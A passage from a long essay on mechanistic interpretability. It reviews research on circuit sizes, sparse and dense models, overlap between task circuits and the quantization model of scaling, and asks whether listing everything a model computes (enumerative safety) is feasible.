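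The choice of search method matters for forecasts because a method may do worse on larger models. On the copying task, the circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues found with ACDC grew by a factor of 5.6 between Pythia-70m and Pythia-1.4b. Their edge counts for the faster attribution method imply growth by a factor of about 19, from roughly 600 edges to 11,400, although those circuits had to recover only half the accuracy. The models and the task are the same, so the difference in growth comes from the method and the standard it had to meet. The smallest adequate circuits may grow more slowly than either set.

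Researchers tend to use rougher search methods on larger models because careful ones take too long. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) reports that ACDC took about five hours on an A100 data-centre GPU to find the circuit for a single prompt in GPT-2 Large, while attribution methods took less than ten seconds. If researchers use careful searches on small models and quick ones on large models, a single curve of explanation size against model size will be too steep.

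### Harder searches, smaller circuits

Most circuit studies use many sentences built from one template. Wu and Barez instead looked for the circuit behind a model's answer to a single question. Many of their questions came from MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, and their main model was Meta's Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, whose graph has 386,713 edges.

The standard search is an attribution method, which estimates each edge's effect on the answer and keeps the edges with the largest effects. These estimates are noisy on a single prompt, and they can miss edges that matter together but look unimportant separately. Wu and Barez therefore had GPT-4o write nine paraphrases of each question. They scored the edges separately for the original and each paraphrase, built a circuit from each set of scores, and kept the one that performed best on the original question.

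They judged circuits by the correct option's lead, which is its logit minus the average logit of the incorrect options. For comparison, they also measured the model's lead on a corrupted prompt, which keeps the options but replaces the question with "Which is the most possible answer?" The score is

score = 1 − |model's lead − circuit's lead| ÷ |model's lead − model's lead on the corrupted prompt|

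and negative results count as zero. Suppose the model's lead is 5 logits on the real question and 1 on the corrupted prompt. A circuit with a lead of 2.6 scores 0.4, and so does one with a lead of 7.4. Unlike the usual percentage, this score penalises a circuit that overshoots, and it always lies between 0 and 1.

With 5,000 edges, or 1.3% of the graph, the best of the ten circuits scored 0.6 on average. The standard search needed about 200,000 edges to do as well. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has about 1.6 million edges, a circuit of 5,000 edges scored 0.4 on average, and the standard search could not reach that score even with 300,000. Someone using only the standard search would have concluded that these answers depend on a large part of the model.

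A score of 0.4 is modest, though, because the circuit still misses the model's lead by 60% of the difference that the question makes. A circuit can score 0.4 while favouring the wrong options. For example, if the model's leads were 1 and −3, a circuit with a lead of −1.4 would score 0.4. Randomly chosen circuits score 0.1 to 0.2 on multiple-choice questions in the smaller Llama model, so 0.4 is closer to chance than to a perfect match. The best of ten random circuits scored only about 0.2 until the circuits exceeded 50,000 edges, so picking the best of ten does not by itself explain the result.

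Each of these circuits also covers only one question, and Wu and Barez chose it for its score on that question. Five thousand edges are still far more than a person could read to understand one answer.

Circuits with the same number of edges scored lower in the larger model. This suggests explanations still grow with model size under a better search, but it could also mean that ten candidates are too few for a graph four times as large. Adding paraphrases never lowered the score of the best circuit, although each one helped less than the last. The upper bound therefore depends partly on how long researchers search.

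In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) applied a different search method to Code Llama-13B, a Meta model for programming, using 32 H100 GPUs. They report that circuits in large models can have hundreds of edges even when they make up a tiny fraction of the graph, and that they remain hard to interpret fully. They also warn that a circuit can match the model's outputs perfectly and still misrepresent how the model computes them.

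Their warning limits what we can conclude from smaller circuits. A search that rewards few edges and a high score may find edges that produce the right answer by a different method from the full model's. The circuit's size is then an upper bound on the number of edges needed to pass the test, but a real explanation of the model could be larger.

### Which units to count

Researchers often build circuits from SAE latents because they expect circuits of neurons to be too large. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that this expectation came largely from how earlier researchers made the comparison. They studied subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B using four sentence patterns, some of which put another noun between the subject and its verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars have".

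An MLP first computes a value for each of its neurons and then mixes these values into an output vector. Earlier comparisons treated each number in the output vector as a neuron. Arora and colleagues used the values before mixing, and their circuits were about 100 times smaller. They suggest this is because the MLP applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which encourages features to line up with single neurons. Nothing comparable favours the individual numbers in the output.

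Neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than SAE circuits after this change. Arora and colleagues then switched from an attribution method that needed ten backward passes to one that needs a single pass and works better on deep networks. This closed the gap with SAEs trained on MLP outputs. About 200 neurons now reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly, and ablating them removed nearly all of it. Better units and a better search both contributed, so an experimenter who changed only one would have drawn the wrong conclusion about neurons.

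The figure of 200 is hard to compare with the circuit sizes in earlier sections. Arora and colleagues count the same neuron at two positions in a sentence as two units, count neurons rather than edges, and leave attention out of the circuit. Agreement is also one of the easier behaviours to reproduce.

Neurons are already part of the model, so listing them instead of latents avoids training a dictionary and introduces no reconstruction error. However, a neuron may respond to several unrelated things, so 200 neurons could take longer to describe than 200 latents. Some neurons do have clear roles. When Arora and colleagues asked Llama for the capital of the state a given city is in, they found small groups of neurons that represented steps such as identifying the city's state, and they could change the answer by adjusting those neurons.

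### Training a model to have small circuits

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to avoid tangled circuits by changing how models learn. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small language models, most with eight layers, on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They started with dense models and gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few places, which left the model little room to spread one concept over many neurons.

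The team wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two ways of continuing a piece of code. In one task, it must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or one place where a layer reads from or writes to the running total. For each task, the team gave every node an on-off switch and trained the switches to keep both the task error and the number of nodes left on low. Nodes that were off stayed fixed at their average activation over the training text. The circuit's edges are the nonzero weights between the nodes left on.

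A circuit at the usual target loss of 0.15 nats typically gives the right answer a probability of about 86%. At any given loss, circuits in the sparse model had about a sixteenth as many edges as circuits in a dense model that predicted code equally well. When the team ablated a circuit and left the rest of the sparse model running, performance on the task collapsed.

Search quality affected even these results. The team tuned the pruning settings separately for each pair of model and task, using 256 pruning runs each time. Results were generally poor early in the tuning and dramatically better by the end. Pruning with trained switches also produced much smaller circuits than simply ranking nodes by attribution. If this kind of pruning works better on sparse models than on dense ones, part of the 16-fold difference comes from the search.

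The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in the first MLP activates on any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it determines which mark the model writes. The published diagram includes everything the circuit needs to do the task almost perfectly.

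That is as complete as any explanation of a language model's behaviour has been, but it covers only one task. The two neurons and two attention channels at its centre have 41 edges to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses 9 of them. To explain what these parts do on all inputs, someone would also have to account for the other 32.

The gap is wider for a harder task, in which the model closes either a flat list or a nested one. A simplified drawing of that circuit has 7 nodes and 4 edges, but its six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the model. The drawing also leaves out 59 other attention channels and neurons, with another 1,217 edges. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues are optimistic that someone could work out the string circuit without knowing the task in advance, but they think this would be difficult for the list circuit. Interpreting each circuit by hand took about a day, and they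 had picked three tasks that looked simple.

The explanation of the list circuit passed an unusually demanding test: it predicted mistakes that nobody had yet seen. The circuit estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far. If that is right, a very long list should dilute the average until the model no longer detects the nesting. The full sparse model made this mistake, and it also made errors when a comment before the list contained a stray bracket.

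### Wider models and their cost

In most of the Pythia measurements, larger models had larger circuits. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues found the opposite when they made their models wider but kept the number of nonzero weights fixed. The wider models predicted code better and had smaller circuits. Their connections were spread over more neurons, so each neuron could do a narrower job.

When the team allowed more nonzero weights in a model of fixed width, its predictions improved but its circuits grew, so circuits in sparse models do not always shrink with scale. Widening the model improved the tradeoff between capability and circuit size, but a much more capable model would presumably still need more working connections. The team says that going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable remains a challenge.

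Sparse models also take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of the same capability. Some of this waste may be avoidable, since many neurons die during training, as latents do in SAEs. But GPUs are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers, and a sparse model's weights are scattered. On an H100, the hardware that handles solid blocks can do about 989 trillion operations a second, while the rest of the chip can do about 60 trillion. The researchers argue that even hardware designed for scattered weights would still be slower, because it would need extra space for wiring. Leo Gao, the lead author, calls this "a terrible cost" in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*.

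The paper concludes that it will be infeasible to use the method to interpret frontier models fully, or to train interpretable frontier models from scratch. It proposes two smaller projects. One is to build sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, and look for circuit patterns that might recur in frontier models. The other is to explain a frontier model only on a narrow set of important inputs, such as those involving deception.

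They are also unsure whether the method would give readable explanations even with unlimited compute. Single weights are very small units, so even under optimistic assumptions a complex behaviour would have an extremely large circuit, and people might need AI systems to understand it. Capable models may also do some tasks in ways that have no simple description.

### Reading one weight at a time

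A complete explanation of a sparse model would have to include the purpose of each nonzero weight. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested how often a short description can partly explain a weight's purpose. They set one weight to zero, found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most, and asked a language model to write up to 100 short rules for predicting those places. A rule might be "the current word is *import* or *from*".

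To score a rule, they switched the weight off everywhere and then restored it only where the rule applied. A good rule had to recover at least 75% of the lost performance and apply to no more than half of all tokens. Restoring the weight only where the rule did not apply had to recover no more than 25%. In the strictest version of the test, the rule had to keep working on ten new samples of text.

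They sampled MLP weights from the sparse code model, from Pythia-70m, and from a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories. The two story models came from *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026).

| Model | Nonzero weights whose rule fits the original text | Nonzero weights whose rule passes the strictest test |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse code model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
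| Sparse story model | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense story model | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly makes single weights easier to describe. This held with four different language models writing the rules, although the success rates shifted by up to about 30 percentage points on a less strict test. About 85% of the sparse code model's nonzero weights still have no reliable rule. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that the great majority of the model's weights are zero and need no explanation, but the nonzero weights are the ones that compute something. Some of the failures may come from the form of the rules, which mostly use one or two neighbouring tokens and cannot easily express conditions such as "inside an unfinished string".

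A successful rule also describes only when a weight matters, so someone would still have to work out what the weight does at those times. One neuron in the code model, which at first sight simply detects numbers, has nine nonzero input weights. The method produced a separate rule for each weight, including rules for numbers with one, two and three digits. Describing the weights was more precise than describing the neuron as a whole, but it took nine statements instead of one.

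### Making ordinary models sparse

The nine-edge circuit shows that some network can close strings using nine edges, which in effect puts an upper bound on how complicated the task has to be. An ordinary model might do the task in a more roundabout way, with backups and special cases that an explanation of that model would also have to cover.

Some evidence suggests that sparse and dense models work alike. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues found that the two kinds of model did poorly on largely the same tokens, matching about as closely as dense models trained from different random starting points. The long lists that caused errors in the sparse model also caused errors in dense models of similar capability. Neither result is conclusive, because different mechanisms can fail on the same inputs, and any model that averages over the text would be vulnerable to long lists, whatever the rest of its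 circuit looked like.

The team also tried to connect the dense and sparse models directly, using what they call bridges. A bridge before each attention block and each MLP translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back. The team trained the bridges together with the sparse model. The goal was for a computation to start in one model, cross to the other at any bridge, and end with nearly the same predictions as the dense model.

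They then tested two such circuits using four-layer dense and sparse models. In the sparse model, they found a channel that represented the type of quotation mark, changed its value from double to single, and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar change to a channel that tracked whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These channels therefore correspond to something that the dense model uses. But a circuit is mostly a claim about the connections between channels, and the tests did not check whether those correspond too.

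Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, start from a trained model instead of training a sparse one alongside it. They approximate a weight matrix W as the product AB of two matrices whose entries are mostly zero. Each column of A and the matching row of B form one unit, which reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. Researchers can search for circuits among these units as they would among neurons or latents.

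Sparse connections are essential to the method. Yan and colleagues also split a GPT-2 small matrix exactly into units that each connect to almost all of its inputs and outputs. GPT-2 small's MLPs have 3,072 neurons and an output of 768 numbers, so one such unit can have up to 3,840 edges, and a circuit with few units can still be large when measured in edges. Circuits made of these units needed more edges than those from the sparse version, even though the sparse version was only approximate.

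The team replaced single MLP matrices in GPT-2 small, in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, and in Qwen3.5-27B. They compared their sparse units with those of a transcoder that degraded the model's predictions by the same small amount. On tasks such as indirect object identification, the team's units needed fewer edges to reach the same performance. The Qwen3.5-27B result matters for extrapolation because the model is recent, large and not trained to be interpretable. But the team replaced only one matrix in it and left the rest of the model as dense as before.

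The team has replaced all the attention and MLP matrices at once only in GPT-2 small, where the errors built up from layer to layer and the loss was 3.90 nats. Retraining the nonzero entries lowered the loss to 3.44 nats, about the same as that of a model of the same size and sparsity that the team trained from scratch on more than 100 times as much text.

That comparison seems to favor the method, but the resulting circuits are limited evidence about GPT-2. The team retrained the entries to predict text rather than to imitate GPT-2, so the replacement may have learned to do some things differently. They also scored each circuit against the replacement, not the original model. The replacement is also much less sparse than OpenAI's sparsest models, keeping about 32% of the original number of weights compared with 0.1% for OpenAI's.

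The circuits found in sparse models may not be right even for those models. Drori reproduced the main results of the OpenAI study and presented evidence that the pruned circuits are unfaithful to what the sparse models compute. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits do not fully pass causal scrubbing. In early tests, replacing the supposedly irrelevant activations with ones from random text did much more harm than replacing them with averages. Some of the nodes they left out may therefore matter in ways that averages conceal.

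If the circuits are broadly right, the 16-fold difference between sparse and dense models has two possible explanations. Dense models may carry out equally simple computations that superposition has mixed together, in which case better units could remove most of the difference. Or ordinary training may produce more complicated mechanisms, which no choice of units would make as small. The smaller circuits that Yan and colleagues found in ordinary models support the first explanation, as do the neuron circuits in Llama. Neither study shows how much of the difference better units would remove, because neither compared its circuits with those of a sparse model that does the same tasks equally well and has circuits as small as OpenAI's.

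## How do explanations of single behaviours add up to an account of the whole model?

The size of an explanation of the whole model depends on how many behaviours the model has and how many units their circuits share, so it can be large even if every circuit is small. Researchers have measured this overlap for only a handful of tasks. In one set of measurements on a single model, adding a second task barely lengthened the list of attention heads and MLPs but nearly doubled the list of neurons. Some studies suggest that models reuse mechanisms across tasks and languages, which would make the total smaller, while others suggest that models do even simple arithmetic with thousands of narrow rules, which would make it larger.

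### Adding circuits together

Suppose researchers have explained K behaviours, each with a circuit of s units on average. A list that covers all K behaviours must include the union of the circuits, meaning every unit that appears in at least one of them. The union's size ranges from s units, if the circuits are identical, to K × s, if no two circuits share a unit. For a million behaviours with 1,000 units each, the union could have anywhere from a thousand to a billion units.

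A simple formula for the cases in between is

union = s × K^γ

where γ is 0 for identical circuits and 1 for circuits with nothing in common. The table uses three values of γ, chosen purely for illustration, and sets s at 1,000.

| γ | Union for 1,000 behaviours | Union for 1 million behaviours | New units added by the millionth behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 7,900 | 63,000 | 0.02 |
| 0.6 | 63,000 | 4 million | 2.4 |
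| 0.9 | 500,000 | 250 million | 230 |

For a million behaviours, raising γ from 0.3 to 0.9 makes the union about 4,000 times larger. Even if better units made every circuit 100 times smaller, the union at γ = 0.9 would have 2.5 million units, 40 times as many as the union of the original circuits at γ = 0.3.

### What different tasks have in common

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared circuits for six tasks in five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters. The tasks were two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, indirect object identification, questions about the colours of objects, and two sets of science exam questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, the researchers ranked the model's units by attribution and took the top 10% as that example's circuit. The task's circuit contained the units that appeared in at least half of the example circuits.

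They first asked whether a task's circuit is consistent from one example to the next. Their measure is

reuse = average of (units in both the example's circuit and the task's circuit ÷ units in the example's circuit)

The median reuse was 88.6% when the units were whole attention heads and MLPs, but 3.9% when they were single neurons. At the neuron level, nearly all of an example's circuit therefore lay outside the circuit for its task.

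They then tested whether a circuit is specific to its task. They set a circuit's activations to zero and compared the drop in accuracy on its own task with the drop from zeroing other tasks' circuits. For circuits of heads and MLPs, zeroing the task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than zeroing the others. For circuits of neurons, the difference was 29.4 points. A second attribution method gave a similar contrast.

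Li and Subramani also report how many units the circuits have in common, so we can calculate the average size of the union of two tasks' circuits. The last column gives the value of γ that would produce the growth from one task to two.

| Model and units | Average circuit | Units in common | Union of two circuits | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, heads and MLPs | 23 | 20 | 26 | 0.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, heads and MLPs | 58 | 30 | 86 | 0.6 |
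| Gemma-2-2B, neurons | 2,200 | 90 | 4,300 | 0.97 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, neurons | 2,100 | 100 | 4,100 | 0.96 |

Gemma's neuron circuits for the six tasks share few neurons. Their sizes add up to about 13,000 neurons, and subtracting the overlap between every pair leaves about 11,700. The union of the six circuits must be at least that large, because this calculation subtracts too much when a neuron belongs to three or more circuits.

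This growth cannot continue for long. Gemma-2-2B has about 240,000 neurons, so at 2,200 new neurons per task it would run out after about 110 tasks. Any further task would have to use neurons already used in others. The explanation would keep growing even after the list of neurons stopped, because a reader would need to know what each neuron does in each task. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) points out that a shared attention head may respond to different facts in different tasks and affect later components differently.

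The low γ for heads and MLPs is less encouraging than it looks for the same reason. Gemma-2-2B has only 234 of them, so a complete list is short, but knowing that a particular MLP takes part in a task explains very little. In Llama-3.2-3B, the 17 components that belong to all six circuits are 14 MLPs and three heads, one of which attends mainly to the marker at the start of the text. The model may need these components for almost anything it does, in which case the overlap does not show that the tasks share an algorithm.

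The choice of attribution method also affects the overlap. The head-and-MLP circuits that the two methods found for the same task shared an average of 23% of their combined units, compared with 56% for circuits that one method found for two different tasks.

The researchers repeated the experiment with SAE latents in Gemma-2-2B. The average task circuit had 226 latents, compared with 2,242 neurons. Much of this tenfold difference comes from the 10% rule. The researchers ranked all 240,000 neurons but only the 11,000 to 31,000 latents whose activations changed when they altered the prompt, so each example's circuit started with far fewer latents. More usefully, they found that removing the latents did about as much damage as removing the neurons, and the damage was about as specific to the task. Latents were also somewhat more consistent. Their average reuse was 17.3%, compared with 9.4% for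 neurons.

The SAEs were incomplete, however. In one layer, they left 53% of the variation in the activations unexplained. The researchers added the missing part back and held it fixed, so the 226 latents did not have to reproduce it.

The units common to a task's examples may not explain how the model does the task. In indirect object identification, removing the 256 latents that recurred across examples left Gemma's accuracy at 100%, but removing each example's own top latents made the right name far less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the common latents represent the sentence template, while the latents that select the name differ between examples. Counting this task as one behaviour with one circuit would leave out the units that determine the answer.

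### One task, several mechanisms

The number of behaviours, K, is therefore hard to define. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026, *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*) tested whether a circuit found on one version of a task also works on others. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing details such as the sentence structure or the number of people mentioned. They searched for circuits containing 5% of each model's edges in GPT-2 small and two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They counted a circuit as failing to transfer if it scored lower on another variant than that variant's own circuit did, by more than the noise from the choice of test prompts.

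| Result for a pair of variants | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both circuits transfer | 43 |
| Only one circuit transfers | 86 |
| Neither circuit transfers | 7 |

Some failures were large. In one task, the model reads a list of objects in boxes and then says what a particular box contains. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for retrieving the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that task variant, but only 0.27 when the model had to retrieve the eighth object.

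When only one circuit transfers, one mechanism may contain the other, or the two may partly overlap. The seven pairs in which neither circuit transfers are better evidence of separate mechanisms. Even in these pairs, the circuits typically shared 45% of their combined edges, so covering both variants takes only about 38% more edges than covering one. Treating every variant as a new behaviour increases K, but each variant adds far fewer edges than a whole circuit contains.

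The noise estimate does not include variation between circuit searches. In the Pythia copying experiments, different searches found different circuits for the same mechanism. Some failures to transfer may therefore reflect the search rather than the model, although a fall from 0.93 to 0.27 is hard to explain this way.

Rai and colleagues also searched for a single circuit using an equal mixture of addition and box questions. In Llama-3.1-8B, this circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition, the same as the circuit found on addition alone. On the box questions it scored 0.70, compared with 0.60 for the circuit found on box questions alone. Neither single-task circuit worked on the other task.

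The mixed circuit had as many edges as each dedicated circuit. Of its edges, 28% were in both dedicated circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit and 2% in neither. It included 43% of the addition circuit's edges but did addition equally well, so the dedicated circuit must have contained many edges it did not need. Adding up the sizes of separately found circuits can therefore greatly overstate how many units it takes to cover all the tasks. But a circuit that covers a broad range of inputs can also combine several mechanisms, which researchers would still have to separate to explain what the model does.

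### Arithmetic by thousands of small rules

One simple task can also require a long explanation. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how Llama 3 8B completes prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They report similar results for three other models, including Llama 3 70B.

A circuit of attention heads and MLPs accounted for 96% of the model's performance. In the MLPs of the last 16 layers, where the answer forms, about 200 neurons per layer, or 3,200 in total, were enough for each of the four basic arithmetic operations.

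Most of these neurons seem to follow simple rules. One activates when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to a remainder, such as whether the first number is even, or to a pattern of digits. Each rule favours many possible answers, but many rules each raise the right answer's score slightly. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics".

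An automatic procedure matched 91% of the neurons to at least one type of rule. To test the account, the researchers switched off all the neurons matched to one type of rule. On prompts where that rule applied, average accuracy fell by 29 percentage points from 95%, a larger drop than on other prompts. Other rules still supported the right answer, which may be why accuracy did not fall further.

Summarising thousands of neurons with a few types of rule makes the explanation much shorter, but the summary would not predict the model's mistakes. Prompts that the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average than prompts it got right, but those neurons gave the right answer slightly less support in total. The team had expected wrong answers to come from having too few relevant rules. Predicting an error would require knowing how strongly each neuron responds as well as which rule it follows.

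The four operations give another estimate of overlap. About 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it. If that holds for all 3,200 neurons in each circuit, the four circuits contain between 7,500 and 9,300 different neurons, compared with 12,800 if they had none in common. This corresponds to a γ between 0.6 and 0.8, which is lower than for neurons in unrelated tasks but still high for tasks this similar.

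Later studies found that models share more neurons across different ways of writing the same problem. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, identified important neurons in three Llama 3 models for arithmetic written as symbols, Python code and word problems. The overlap between formats was highest among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer and declined when they included more. The models therefore seem to have a core of shared neurons and others specific to each format, and a more complete circuit would include more of the format-specific neurons.

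The team also copied the common neurons' activations from a format in which the model was right to one in which it was wrong, which corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction. However, these neurons are in layers where the answer is already present, so the team may have copied the finished answer. This possibility weakens the evidence for a common mechanism.

Researchers also disagree about whether a bag of heuristics is the best description of how models do arithmetic. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix and add them by combining rotations, like moving the hands of a clock. The helix also matters for subtraction and, to some degree, for multiplication and division. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) presents evidence that separate groups of neurons produce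 the digits in different positions, and describes this as a structured process that is more than a set of heuristics.

These accounts can lead to very different explanation sizes for the same neurons. If thousands of range and remainder rules are parts of one rotating representation, a short description of that representation could replace many of them, but an explanation has to list them if they are separate memorised rules. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) describes the mechanism as still under debate.

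### A model that keeps adding rarer skills

How might the number of behaviours grow with model size? Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suggest that a model's abilities consist of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. Their hypothesis has three parts:

- A model has either learned a quantum or not, and its performance depends on which ones it has learned.
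- Models learn the most useful quanta first, so scaling a model up adds quanta further down the same list.
- The frequency with which text calls for the k-th quantum is proportional to k^−(1+α).

Quanta follow the frequency law used earlier for features, so a model that has learned the first n quanta has a reducible loss proportional to n^−α. If each quantum takes up C parameters, a model with N parameters can learn roughly N/C quanta. Its reducible loss then falls as N^−α, which matches the power laws that researchers observe.

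The model's main prediction is that the number of quanta grows in proportion to the number of parameters. If each quantum takes about the same effort to explain, a network 10,000 times larger needs an explanation 10,000 times longer. Training data can keep the number of quanta below what the parameters would allow, because a network needs enough examples of each skill to learn it. The number of quanta then grows as D^(1/(1+α)), where D is the amount of data. With the paper's estimate of α = 0.083 from the Pythia models, ten times as much data gives 8.4 times as many quanta.

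Most of the added quanta would rarely matter. With α at 0.083, ten times as many quanta would cut the reducible loss by only 17%, and halving the loss would take about 4,200 times as many. A complete account would still have to include these rare skills.

The best evidence for the theory comes from an artificial task with 500 subtasks of different frequencies. Larger networks solved more of the subtasks and learned them roughly from most to least frequent. Each subtask had a fairly sharp threshold, but the average loss fell smoothly.

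The evidence from language models is weaker. Michaud, Liu and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouped together those whose loss depended on the model's parameters in similar ways. Many groups corresponded to a recognisable skill, such as continuing a numbered sequence. Group size fell with rank as a power law with exponent −1.24, while the theory predicted −1.08. The researchers put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the two are compatible. But an exponent of −1.24 would make α 0.24, and halving the reducible loss would then take only 18 times as many quanta, rather than 4,200 times as many.

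The prediction that explanations grow in proportion to parameters assumes that each quantum needs its own fixed number of parameters, whatever the value of α. The researchers acknowledge that quanta may build on one another, in which case a new skill could need only a few extra connections between existing parts. They say their riskiest assumption is that everything a model learns comes in separate pieces. Predictions for most tokens improved at several model sizes, which suggests that each prediction depends on many quanta or that learning is gradual. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the theory usually underestimates how quickly loss falls with more training steps.

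### Evidence for shared mechanisms

The total explanation could grow much more slowly than the number of behaviours if models combine a limited set of general mechanisms. An induction head can continue a sequence it has never seen, so one explanation covers a huge number of inputs. Li and Subramani suggest that some of the overlap they found may come from such general operations, and that reusing them may let models handle new situations.

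*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) cites a study by Merullo and colleagues in which the circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 Medium shared 78% of its attention heads with a circuit for naming the colours of objects. It describes interventions in that study as evidence that the two tasks also share computational steps. It adds that later researchers found the indirect-object circuit, with some additional edges, at work on altered prompts, but cautions against assuming that circuits are reused in other settings.

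*Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) compared 200 circuits for individual facts in GPT-2 Large. The circuits overlapped much more than random sets of the same size. Random sets are a weak baseline, because Li and Subramani found that even circuits for unrelated tasks can overlap heavily. A comparison with circuits for other tasks would show how much of the overlap is specific to recalling facts.

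In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) tested whether small transformers reuse circuits. They trained a model to add six-digit numbers, worked out its algorithm, and copied its weights into a larger model. They then trained the larger model mainly on subtraction, with some addition, and it used the copied circuits for both operations. This shows that a model can build a new skill on an existing mechanism, though here the researchers had planted that mechanism.

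In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. It was active in ordinary sums, and also when Haiku worked out the year of a citation or filled in a spreadsheet. One explanation of that feature therefore covers part of several behaviours that would be separate items in a list of tasks.

Lindsey and colleagues also found that Haiku uses some circuits for particular languages and others that work across languages. The cross-language circuits were more prominent in Haiku than in a smaller, less capable model. If sharing generally increases with model size, γ could fall as models grow, and extrapolating from the overlap in small models would overstate the total. This comparison covers only two models and one kind of sharing.

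## What do the trends imply for enumerative safety?

Current measurements give little support to the full version of enumerative safety, in which researchers list everything in a model and show that none of it is dangerous. The main obstacle is showing that the list omits nothing important, and no measured trend suggests that researchers are close to doing so. The length of the list is a smaller problem, because AI systems could probably label billions of items at a price a large company can afford. Weaker aims, such as explaining one incident or checking for one dangerous ability, need smaller explanations, and different trends are relevant to them.

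### Is the explanation too long to use?

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that it is in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), a magazine article that recommends putting fewer resources into the field. In outline:

1. People can use an explanation only if it is short, ideally short enough to hold in short-term memory. That means about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte.
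2. A frontier model stores its abilities in terabytes of weights.
3. If a kilobyte could capture what those weights do, developers could probably have built a far simpler model in the first place.
4. Therefore a faithful explanation that people can use is probably out of reach.

The first premise is too strict. Enumerative safety requires someone to judge each item on the list, but it doesn't require one person to grasp the whole list at once. Programmers find and fix faults in large programs without holding the whole program in short-term memory.

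An explanation could also be much larger than a kilobyte but much smaller than a terabyte. At six bytes per word, an explanation a thousandth the size of a one-terabyte model would contain about 170 million words. One person reading 250 words a minute would need about 11,000 hours, or between five and six working years, to read it, and a hundred people could divide it up and finish in three weeks. If explanations grow in proportion to parameters, as Michaud, Liu and colleagues' theory of separate skills predicts, the explanation of a model ten times larger would take the same team over half a year. The factor of a thousand is only an illustration, and reading is easier than understanding, but an organisation could handle a text of that length.

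Hendrycks and Hiscott's second point is harder to answer. They argue that compression loses edge cases, which account for much of a model's complexity and are often where the risks arise. In Llama 3 8B, for example, a few types of rule summarise thousands of arithmetic neurons, but the summary doesn't predict which sums the model gets wrong.

Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, replies to a more general version of the argument from length, in which faithful explanations grow more complex as systems do, until they are useless. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), he argues that AI researchers should be at least as ambitious as biologists, because neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, and biologists make progress on systems that are harder to study. *On Optimism for Interpretability*, an essay from Goodfire, a company that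 develops interpretability tools, adds that researchers have perfect access to a model and can run as many experiments on it as their compute allows.

These are good reasons to expect more discoveries, but they don't show how long a complete explanation would be, since perfect access to a network doesn't make its explanation any shorter. Biologists understand a great deal about cells without having listed everything in one, so the comparison with biology supports interpretability research better than it supports enumeration. The AI Frontiers article instead uses biology to argue for starting with high-level patterns rather than the smallest parts.

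Potts concedes that he cannot point to a safety success story. He writes that recent gains in safety seem to come mostly from behavioural tests, changes to training and good software design. If his livelihood depended on assessing a model's risk, he would rely on adversarial testing in the near term and treat interpretability as a serious long-term investment.

### Could the danger be in the part that nobody has listed?

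A second argument accepts a long list but denies that researchers can complete it:

1. A safety claim based on a list of features covers only the features on the list.
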